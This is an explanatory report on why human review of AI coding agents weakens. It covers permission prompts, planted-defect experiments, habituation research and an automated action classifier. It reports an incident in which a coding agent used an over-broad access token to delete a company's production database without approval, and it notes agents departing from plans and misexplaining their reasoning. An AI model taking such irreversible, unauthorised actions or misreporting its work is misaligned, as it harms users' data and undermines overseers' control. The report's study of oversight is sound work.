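# Human oversight of AI coding agents: why review erodes and what could keep engineers engaged

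## Coding agents and the points at which people check them

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a software task, edits files, and runs commands and tests with little step-by-step direction. Older AI coding tools suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. With an agent, the programmer hands over a whole task and comes back to a result. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode are among the best known.

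Estimates of how many people use coding agents vary with who is surveyed. The highest comes from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which found that 90% of professional developers used one at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used one daily. JetBrains sells such tools, though it surveyed more than 15,000 people and weighted the answers to offset familiarity with its own products. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) puts use at work at 59% in late April, up from 31% a year earlier. Its survey was much smaller and also included students, researchers and executives. In that survey, 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on its own. Most of this work therefore still passes in front of a person at some point, and it matters a good deal when that happens.

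### One task from request to release

Suppose an engineer at a subscription company asks an agent, in two sentences, to add refunds to the billing service, which charges customers' cards. The agent searches the repository, the shared store of the project's code and its history, for the files that handle payments. It then writes a plan to add a refunds table to the database, write a function that calls the payment provider, put a button on the page that support staff use, and write tests. Many tools can pause here for plan approval, where a person accepts or rejects the plan before the agent carries it out. An engineer who reads the plan carefully might notice that it doesn't cover partial refunds.

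Once the work starts, the agent edits files, but it also has to install the payment provider's software library and later run a command that changes the structure of a test database. Depending on the settings, each of these two actions brings up a permission prompt, where the engineer reads the command and approves or rejects it. Engineers can also allow whole classes of command beforehand, so that no prompt appears for them.

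When the agent finishes, the engineer opens the diff, which shows the lines added, removed or altered, perhaps 400 of them across eleven files. The agent has also written and run tests, short programs that feed known inputs to the new code and compare the results with the right answers. All of them pass, including one that checks that refunding a $40 payment returns $40 and another that checks that refunding a nonexistent payment produces an error message.

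The code still has a fault. When the payment provider is slow to reply, the billing service stops waiting and sends the refund request again, so the customer gets the money twice. No test simulates a slow provider. Engineers can call this a silent defect, meaning a fault in code that looks plausible and passes the available tests. To catch it, a reviewer has to think of slow replies even though the code looks complete.

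The engineer next opens a pull request (PR), a proposed code change for others to check before it is added to the shared code. An automated system runs the tests again, and a colleague reads the diff, leaves comments and approves. Merging the PR adds the change to the shared code, and the company then releases the new version to production, the live systems that customers use. If someone notices the double refunds a week later, the team can revert the change, which restores the old code. This prevents further double refunds but doesn't recover the money already paid out.

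### Code and actions

The diff, the tests and the PR all concern the code that the agent produced, while permission prompts concern what the agent does as it produces that code. A person can check the code perfectly and still miss serious harm from the agent's actions. For example, while trying to fix a failing test, the agent might empty a database table that it has mistaken for test data, or print the payment provider's secret key into a log that half the company can read. Neither action would appear in the diff, which lists only changes to files in the repository. The colleague who opens the PR would see some refund code and nothing wrong, and reverting the PR would not restore the data or make the key secret again.

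Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Euronews (2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the company's database during a routine task, without human approval, and that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab. According to this account, the agent found an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a single deletion command. The token gave access to the customer's entire account, far more than the job needed. The deletion took effect at once, although users who deleted the same data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

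Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands that programs send. This account comes from Railway itself, which has an interest in who is blamed, but the mechanics are clear enough. The deletion required no change to PocketOS's code, so a code reviewer would have had nothing to review.

Many people who carefully review the code their agents write still approve some of the agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about code review and, separately, about seven types of action, including running destructive commands, reading secrets and changing production settings. Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with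 67% of the other respondents, a gap small enough to be chance. Only 20% of the whole sample logged or audited what their agents did. For many of the rest, the permission prompt may be the only point at which anyone looks at an action.

The percentages are rough because they come from volunteers' reports of their own habits, and the researchers found those volunteers mostly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform. The comparison is more reliable because the same people answered both sets of questions. One partial exception was that respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without checking, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

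### What engineers do to keep watch

The tools are designed for engineers to check agents at prompts and PRs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is the closest look so far at how engineers use these checkpoints. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, all of whom used agents for professional work at least weekly, and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. From the interviews, the researchers identified four kinds of oversight work.

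Some oversight happens before the agent has a task. Developers keep a file of standing instructions in the repository, list things the agent must never delete, or confine it to an isolated environment. For the billing service, this might mean a rule that the agent may not connect to the production database. Some participants spent a lot of time on configuration, while one used the default mode and had barely looked at the settings. Several felt they had little control whatever they did, since an agent sometimes followed its instructions and sometimes did something unrelated.

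Joint planning comes next. Developers drafted plans with the agent, debated design choices with it, split large tasks into small pieces they could test separately, and occasionally wrote the few crucial lines themselves. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a project, because it would make an important technical decision in one place and contradict it hours later. It is hard to know how much detail a plan needs. Experienced engineers take many security and reliability requirements for granted. For example, most people asking for a refund feature would not think to specify that it should refund each customer only once.

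Live monitoring, which means watching the agent work and stepping in, was rare. Most participants never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it ran, and the others skimmed it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took too long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that small tasks made watching seem unnecessary. A year later, 57% of the respondents to Wu and colleagues said that they watched agent output and intervened when needed. The two findings may be compatible, because someone who only glances at the output occasionally, as the interviewees did, could honestly give that answer. Habits may also have changed in the meantime.

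Participants talked most about the remaining kind of oversight, reviewing the code after the agent had written it. One read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Others let the agent work unchecked when they were building a prototype that nobody would depend on. Developers repeatedly complained that they had only a superficial understanding of code they had not written, and one spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. They also complained that each time the agent fixed a problem it might alter other parts of the code, so they had to read everything again. The volume of code made both problems worse.

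So they took shortcuts. The most familiar is to treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. Test results are far quicker to read than code, and one participant argued that if people could guarantee the tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all. That reasoning is hard to fault, but the tests are difficult to guarantee. In the example above, the double refund passes every test. When the same agent writes both the code and the tests, it can easily overlook the same situation in both.

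Another shortcut was to judge the work by the plan. If the plan looked sound, participants assumed that the agent had followed it, even though they also described agents departing from their plans. They also skimmed function names, summaries and the agent's explanation of its changes, and took it as a good sign if nothing stood out. Yet one participant estimated that an agent explained its own reasons incorrectly about 10% of the time, and just as confidently as when it was right.

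Trusting an agent's work in an area the developer doesn't know well is the shortcut that should worry a manager most. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The developer did read the code, but it is doubtful how much that review could have caught.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these practices as necessary adaptations by people who have more to check than they can, not as laziness. That seems a fair account of motive, but the interviews did not measure how many faults get through. Seventeen interviews, mostly at one well-resourced company and about fairly small tasks, can establish that these practices exist but not how common they are.

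### What code review was for before agents

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before AI wrote any of it. In 1976 Fagan described a formal procedure, the code inspection, in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. Inspections found defects but were slow and cumbersome, so many organizations moved to a lighter process in which a colleague reads the diff in a software tool at a convenient time and comments beside the lines.

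*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from this lighter kind of review with what they got. The researchers observed and interviewed 17 employees at work, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments (78) were about defects. Of those, 65 concerned logical slips such as a wrong condition, six concerned high-level problems and five concerned security. About twice as many comments (29%) suggested improving code that already worked, for instance by making it more readable or removing unused parts.

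Bacchelli and Bird thought it more likely that the low count of defect comments reflected missed defects than good code, because interviewees complained that reviewers went for easy targets like formatting and missed real mistakes. The underlying difficulty was understanding the change. Among the programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they generally described as deeper and more likely to expose subtle faults. Colleagues did not reliably catch deep errors in the past, so today's reviewers should not be measured against that standard.

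But review also helped people learn, and by most accounts did so well. All but one interviewee brought up this benefit unprompted. Reviewers learned how unfamiliar parts of the system worked, authors picked up better techniques, and more than one person on the team could then repair a given piece of code. Managers valued having such "backup developers".

That job depended on an author who understood the change and could explain it. When an agent writes the refund code, the engineer who asked for it may know little more about it than the colleague who reviews the PR. Review may then have to produce the understanding that it used to pass on from the author.

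When Stack Overflow (2026) asked about 14,300 developers how far they trusted the output of AI tools, 48% said they trusted it when they could easily verify it, the most common answer by a wide margin. How far that trust is justified depends on how well developers check the output, so it matters what weakens those checks and what restores them.

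## How to tell real scrutiny from mere activity

A company that wants to know how carefully its engineers check an agent needs their catch rate, the share of faulty changes or dangerous actions that they detect. Their approval rate, the share of requests that they let through, is easier to collect because the tool can log every click, but it can't stand in for the catch rate.

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 permission requests over a few months, and five of them are dangerous, such as a command that would delete customer records. A careful reviewer refuses those five and another 25 that are harmless but unwanted, such as installing a library the project doesn't need. A careless reviewer reads nothing and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careless reviewer catches on average only 3% of the dangerous ones, or 0.15 of the five, and about six times in seven catches none.

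*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on how to keep AI-built software under independent review, points out that a person who approves 100% of the output of a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. Very high approval rates below 100% can also be a warning. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), Hutchison, Patel and colleagues gave 55 programming students a tool that suggests one line of code at a time, and included deliberately wrong suggestions, such as counting down where the program needed to count up. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the tab key also accepted a larger share of the wrong ones, with a strong correlation of 0.73. This is partly arithmetic, because anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept nearly every wrong suggestion too. A low approval rate doesn't show that review is careful either. If the careless reviewer refused 300 requests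 at random, most of the dangerous ones would still get through.

The catch rate has a loophole of its own, since a reviewer who refuses all 1,000 requests catches every dangerous one and the agent gets nothing done. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, deals with this by separating two things. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell faulty output from sound output, and response bias is how ready the person is to object. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the usual formula for sensitivity, written d′, in a paper about testing how well people work with AI. (They work for an institute that is developing such a test commercially.)

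d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the catch rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the person objects to. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 98% becomes 2. The careless reviewer refuses 3% of the dangerous requests on average and 3% of the harmless ones, so d′ is zero, which means no ability to tell them apart. The careful reviewer scores about 3.3, even if all 25 unwanted requests count as false alarms. (The formula needs a small correction when someone catches everything, because z of 100% is infinite.)

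How readily a reviewer should refuse a request depends on how rare dangerous requests are and how much damage each kind of mistake does. In this example, harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1. If a needless refusal did as much damage as a missed danger, then under Peh and colleagues' formula for the best threshold, the reviewer should approve a request unless its warning signs were at least 199 times as likely to appear in a dangerous request as in a harmless one. If a missed danger did 199 times as much damage as a needless refusal, any sign that pointed towards danger would be enough to refuse. Most people would put a deleted database closer to the second case.

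Logs can't show what share of dangerous requests reviewers catch, because they don't record which of the approved requests were dangerous. Measuring that requires knowing the right answers in advance, and the practical way to do so is to plant faults. Regulators face the same difficulty with AI systems that make decisions about people. In its guidance *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organizations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI and why. It mentions "mystery shopping", which means feeding reviewers deliberately misleading information, only as an option to consider. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a trade-off between checklists and testing whether overseers detect errors. Checklists are cheap but can be based on an untested assumption that oversight works.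 Testing takes a lot of expertise and money, and the results may not carry over to another setting.

### An experiment with planted defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this kind. It analyzes the work of 36 people, ranging from beginners to advanced Python programmers, who each used a coding agent to complete six short tasks. In every task the agent wrote a single function. The function was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks in another two, and in the last two had a fault that made the checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They had to pass the automatic checks before submitting their work, but were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

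Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants thought they had checked the work, based on their ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check it, such as rereading the requirements or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect. One of the 12 regular AI users the researchers had interviewed earlier said that a long exchange could be mindless when the person's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this."

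One silent defect involved refunds and was simpler than the double payment in the billing example above. The function had to calculate what each member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds, as it did cancellations, when it should have subtracted them. For a member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund, the code would return a total of $40 instead of zero.

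To find the defect, a participant had to test a charge together with a refund, or read the code closely enough to see that it never subtracted anything. Rerunning the example that came with the task might not expose it, and neither might asking the agent to check its own code. Even a sensible test that included a cancelled charge could return the right answer.

The researchers followed each silent-defect case through the steps that lead to a fix. There were 71 cases, two per participant, after excluding one with no usable outcome.

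| Step | Cases that got this far | Where the others stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory automatic checks | 65 of 71 | 6 relied on the compulsory checks alone |
| Made a check relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 23 made only generic checks; 2 reached a fix by another route |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 looked into a different risk |
| Recognized the defect | 30 | 5 had the evidence but missed what it meant |
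| Fixed the defect | 26, or 28 with the other route | 4 recognized the defect but did not fix it |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. A manager who judged them by activity would have seen extra checking in 92% of cases and concluded that nearly everyone was diligent. Only six of the 43 failures came from participants who did nothing beyond the compulsory step. More than half came from participants whose checks were too general, such as telling the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. In five cases, participants had output that revealed the problem but didn't notice it. These are perhaps the most discouraging failures, because a log of the tests run would look the same as one from a success.

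The four defects that participants recognized but didn't fix could count as catches in an ordinary code review, where a reviewer only has to notice a fault to hold up the merge. By that looser standard, the catch rate was between 42% and 45%.

### Confidence, time and skill

Participants gave no sign of knowing when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence hardly differed between the defects they fixed and those they left in place. Confidence was also a poor guide to which tasks were hard. One function, meant to merge overlapping class times in the same room, wrongly merged back-to-back classes too. Only one of 12 participants fixed this defect, yet the group's average confidence was 4.08. Average confidence was lowest, at 3.83, on a task where half of the participants fixed the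 defect.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more useful, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. But participants who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. A rating was informative only relative to the same person's usual rating, so a team could not use ratings to rank reviewers.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair, so the difference in time spent looking was smaller. Time is also hard to compare across tasks. The refund task had the highest catch rate, 75%, and the shortest average time, while participants spent longer on the class-times task and nearly all missed the defect. Hutchison and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between how long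 students looked at suggestions and how well they avoided the wrong ones.

Keyboard activity was no better a guide. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, probably because they were reading and thinking. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate and found no reliable marker of success in either.

Programming skill seemed to matter. The share of silent defects fixed rose from 17% among self-described beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend makes sense, since guessing where a function might break takes some knowledge of programming. Experience with AI agents had no measurable connection with success. An engineer who has delegated work to agents for a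 year may be no better at catching their errors than someone who has just started.

### What happened after feedback and after failures

Each participant did the six tasks in two rounds of three, and after the first round the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round (10 of 36) and 51% in the second (18 of 35). They did some extra checking in about 91% of cases in both rounds, but their checks revealed defects more often in the second, when they recognized 19, up from 11. Their confidence on these tasks barely changed, even though many had just learned that code they were sure of was wrong.

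The feedback may well have helped, but every participant received it, so there is no comparison group. By the second round, everyone had also practised on three tasks and got used to the tools. The correct code, the silent defect and the visible failure came in the same order as before, so an observant participant could have guessed where to look. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". That suspicion is reasonable in an experiment, but it may not transfer to a job where most of the code is fine. A difference in difficulty between the sets of tasks is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the researchers varied which set came first. The improvement is large enough to justify a trial that gives feedback to only half of the participants.

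A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, though not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failing checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. This could mean that a single success is enough to make people relax, but only six people had the task in between, and different tasks fell at different points in the sequence. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, though they still call the result suggestive.

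Another reason to treat the 1 in 11 figure with caution is that participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure in that round. Taken literally, the figure would mean that people are much worse at checking after a failure followed by a success than after no failure at all. It seems more likely that the figure is partly bad luck.

### Checking the tests instead of the code

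If reading code is so unreliable, engineers might do better to read the tests, which are shorter. This assumes they can tell a good test from a bad one.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) examined that assumption with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule, and tests rely heavily on assertions. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an AI-written assertion about its output, and judged whether each assertion was correct. The incorrect assertions looked plausible but would reject some correct results.

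Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They did better than guessing, because they rejected incorrect assertions more often than correct ones (49% versus 26%). These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, which means participants had some ability to tell right from wrong, though not much. They did worst on a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common. For that function, 92% of participants recognized the correct assertion, but only 10% caught the incorrect one, which fails when a shared number appears twice in the first list.

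Participants' confidence was again about 4 out of 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly. They took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. They didn't have to repair anything, so the difference supports the idea that detection itself takes time, though some of that time probably went into confirming a suspicion. Ten other developers, who reasoned aloud, used counterexamples (inputs that would break the assertion) mostly after they already thought something was wrong. Intuition played a part in 12 of their 50 judgements but in seven of their 11 errors.

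Plain-English explanations did not help participants overall, contrary to what Kaufman and colleagues had expected. Participants were less accurate when an explanation left out part of what the assertion checked than when it was complete. These incomplete explanations also made them more confident than having no explanation (4.25 against 3.99). This is a concern for engineers who rely on an agent's summary of its own work.

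The two experiments produced conflicting results about skill. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience or knowledge of Python predicted accuracy. Their sample was larger, but the tasks also differed. Their participants judged a rule already in front of them, whereas those in *Looks Fine to Me* often had to think of a situation to test. Programming experience may help more with thinking of situations to test.

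### The limits of short tasks and planted defects

The 39% in *Looks Fine to Me* is an average over six defects whose individual catch rates ran from 8% to 75%. A different choice of defects could have moved it a long way in either direction, so it should not be read as the share of faults that engineers catch at work. The figure also leaves out how often participants "corrected" code that was already right, because the definition of effective oversight covers only planted defects. Comparisons within the study, such as the one between confidence and success, depend less on which defects the researchers chose.

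Real work differs from these tasks in ways that could make faults either harder or easier to catch. A change of several hundred lines has many more places for a defect than a single function does. But engineers usually know their own product and have to live with the consequences of a mistake, while one participant admitted to making less effort because "these tasks felt low stakes". The agent's code was also wrong unnaturally often, in four of every six pieces, which should have put participants on their guard. An engineer whose agent has been right for weeks has less reason to be suspicious, so the laboratory figure could easily overstate how well engineers catch faults at work.

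Kaufman and colleagues used assertions from GPT-3.5-era models, and current models may make fewer errors or different ones. The researchers expect their findings to hold anyway because they were studying people's understanding, not the models' ability. That is plausible, although subtler errors could lower the catch rate further. Neither experiment asked people to approve or refuse an agent's commands, so the catch rate for dangerous actions could be quite different, especially for someone who has already answered hundreds of permission prompts.

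## Habituation: why approval prompts stop being read

An engineer using a coding agent may answer dozens of permission prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands. Psychologists have described three ways attention fails in conditions like these. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection the longer someone keeps watch. The low-prevalence effect is a tendency to miss things because they rarely appear. Any of them could lead the engineer to approve a command that deletes customer records, but they have different remedies, so it helps to know which one is responsible.

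### Warnings that people have seen before

According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), habituation occurs because the brain unconsciously compares each repeat of a warning with a mental model of the earlier ones and responds less if they match. People can therefore stop reading a warning without deciding to. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes a brain-imaging study that found "a dramatic drop" in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning.

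The experiment closest to a permission prompt is in *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013). Participants answered the same pop-up dialog repeatedly, and then the researchers changed some of its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately, according to a review by Vance and colleagues. Because every participant had seen many repetitions, the experiment could not show how much the repetition mattered. *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), by the same researchers, improved the experiment by adding groups who had seen the dialog fewer times. In the plain version of the dialog, heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third of the share under light repetition.

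They also tried designs meant to hold people's attention. Designs that stopped people from closing the dialog immediately raised the share who responded, but some designs still lost their effect with repetition. The two that kept their effect made people interact with the text that had changed.

Vance and colleagues objected that experiments like these show people an unrealistic number of warnings in one short session, so they scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell, partly recovered overnight, but still declined over the week. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps became substantially less likely to heed warnings about the apps' access to their data. The decline was much smaller when the warning kept changing appearance, for instance by turning red or zooming in.

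The objection about unrealistic numbers is weaker for coding agents, which can send 50 prompts in one session. An engineer may also be partly habituated before the first prompt. *The Fog of Warnings*, an online experiment, found that habituation to a frequent non-security notification carried over to a one-time security warning. People paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it, which the researchers attributed to the similarity of the messages, not to tiredness. The field experiment *Trained to accept?* showed variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted more blindly when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement, presumably because they had clicked through so many of those.

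### Long watches and rare targets

Research on the vigilance decrement began during the Second World War. British airborne radar observers looking for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more and more blips as their flights went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial and reported the occasional double step. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy had fallen by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

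Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the decades of debate since then about what declines. Some experiments found that people became worse at telling signals from background events (lower sensitivity, or d′). Others found that people only became more reluctant to report a signal. Klein and Feltmate add that people on a long watch may stop looking for a while, which would reduce both correct detections and false alarms.

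The low-prevalence effect can occur without prolonged monitoring. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for tools in cluttered images somewhat like luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Each image stayed on the screen until the person chose to move on, whereas signals in vigilance experiments are brief (Wolfe 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). False alarms fell as misses rose, so people had mainly become less willing to report a target.

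Expertise offers limited protection. Wolfe's team had radiologists read 100 breast scans, half of which showed cancer, both as a set and mixed into their ordinary work over many months, with their consent. In ordinary work, where cancer is rare, the radiologists missed about 30% of the test cancers, more than twice the share they missed when they read the scans as a set.

Many misses in rapid laboratory searches may be mistaken keypresses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 young adults search images for tools and let half of them correct their previous answer. When 2% of the images contained a tool, those who could correct themselves missed 10% of the tools, and the others missed 31%. People had often seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". The experiment was small, and its participants answered in under three seconds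 on average, much faster than a radiologist reads a scan. But engineers can answer permission prompts just as quickly, and an approved command may finish before they reconsider.

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people wait before answering, have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by adding images known to contain a target and telling people afterwards where it was. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and found more of the rare Ts when the researchers added 50 of these images to a set of 250. Another experiment with two kinds of target suggested that the added images helped mostly with targets like the ones they contained. If the same is true of reviewing commands, practice at spotting deletions might do little to help an engineer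 spot a leaked password.

### Which effect fits permission prompts

The vigilance decrement fits permission prompts least well. A prompt halts the agent until someone answers, so nobody has to watch the screen for it. The decrement is more relevant to engineers who monitor an agent's output for problems as it works.

The low-prevalence effect fits better, because dangerous commands are rare and the prompt stays on the screen until someone answers. But the people in those experiments were searching for a target the whole time. An engineer who wants to finish the refund feature sees the prompt as an interruption to get past and isn't searching for dangerous commands. People in the warning studies were in much the same position, and their attention to the message itself wore off. Habituation is therefore the best explanation of why people stop reading prompts, while rarity may explain some of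 what they miss when they do read them.

A prompt that looks different each time, or that makes the engineer interact with the important part of the command, might counter habituation. It would help less if the engineer already reads every command but has learned to expect nothing bad.

### One dangerous command in each session

The largest test with a coding agent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers to work in an environment set up for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

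The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands past its automated check, which allows routine actions and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, so the remaining figures in the comparison can be calculated.

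| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have been a poor backup for the check, because they blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. If a person had reviewed everything the check allowed and behaved as the testers did, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might read more carefully if they saw fewer prompts, but this experiment didn't test that.

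Anthropic doesn't give the check's false-alarm rate for this experiment. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, so the check evidently doesn't block everything. That figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Testers who click through prompts without reading may get through more of them, which would put more careless people in the 50-plus group from the start. By the fiftieth prompt, testers had usually been working for longer and had learned that prompts were nearly always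 safe, so the vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect could both have contributed. Researchers could separate these causes by randomly assigning people to see few or many prompts over the same working time, and by varying how many of the prompts are dangerous.

Even if habituation during the session caused the whole decline, it would not explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early. Some testers probably already had the habit of clicking through dialogs. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

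That last possibility is the main reason to doubt that 13.6% applies to engineers at work. As in the experiments with planted defects, the testers had little at stake, whereas an engineer on a familiar project could lose customer records and is more likely to recognize the name of the production database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and a working engineer may have seen months of harmless prompts. Higher stakes would probably raise the catch rate, but this experiment can't show by how much.

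Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default on several plans. The check's 89% depends heavily on which dangerous commands went into the test, since a classifier will do best on the kinds of danger its makers anticipated. This objection applies less to the testers' result, although subtler commands would have been harder for them too. An independent group should repeat the experiment with engineers working on their own code. Until then, the experiment is good evidence that people often approve plainly dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence of how often engineers do so at work.

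Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is sensible if people pay more attention when the stakes are real, but the experiment provides no direct evidence that they do.

### Prompts and plans in everyday use

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's usage data. The company takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. It may be right, but the careful reviewer in the earlier example also approved 97%, and most real prompts are probably for safe commands.

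The settings people choose are more revealing. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that switches permission prompts off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules approve any program written in a language such as Python. That comes close to approving everything, because a Python program can delete files just as a typed command can. Changing these settings is a deliberate choice, unlike habituation, but the two may be connected, since someone who no longer reads the prompts loses little by turning them off.

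Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Laziness alone can't easily explain this gap. Users who only wanted to avoid effort would approve plans too, because a plan takes longer to read than a command and someone who rejects it usually has to say what should change.

Habituation explains the gap fairly well, because plans come up less often than commands and differ more from one another. But engineers may also have good reason to reject plans more often. In the billing example, an engineer could send back a reasonable plan because it left out partial refunds, or because they preferred a different page layout. These rejections are part of working out what to build, and they don't show that the engineer would notice a danger.

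Engineers may also find plans easier to check because they know what they want a feature to do, but may not know what every option in a long command does. The people who ask for plans may be more careful than other users to begin with. To test whether people examine plans more closely than commands, researchers would have to plant faults in both and show both to the same people.

### Harm in real sessions

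Anthropic compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that used either manual approval or the automated check. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions for review, and the accounts had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

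These percentages could differ even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 of the manual sessions, including those six, the harmful sessions make up 6.3% of those flagged. If they flag 250 of the automated sessions, perhaps because those run longer and trigger more false alarms, the six harmful ones make up 2.4%. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions in each mode.

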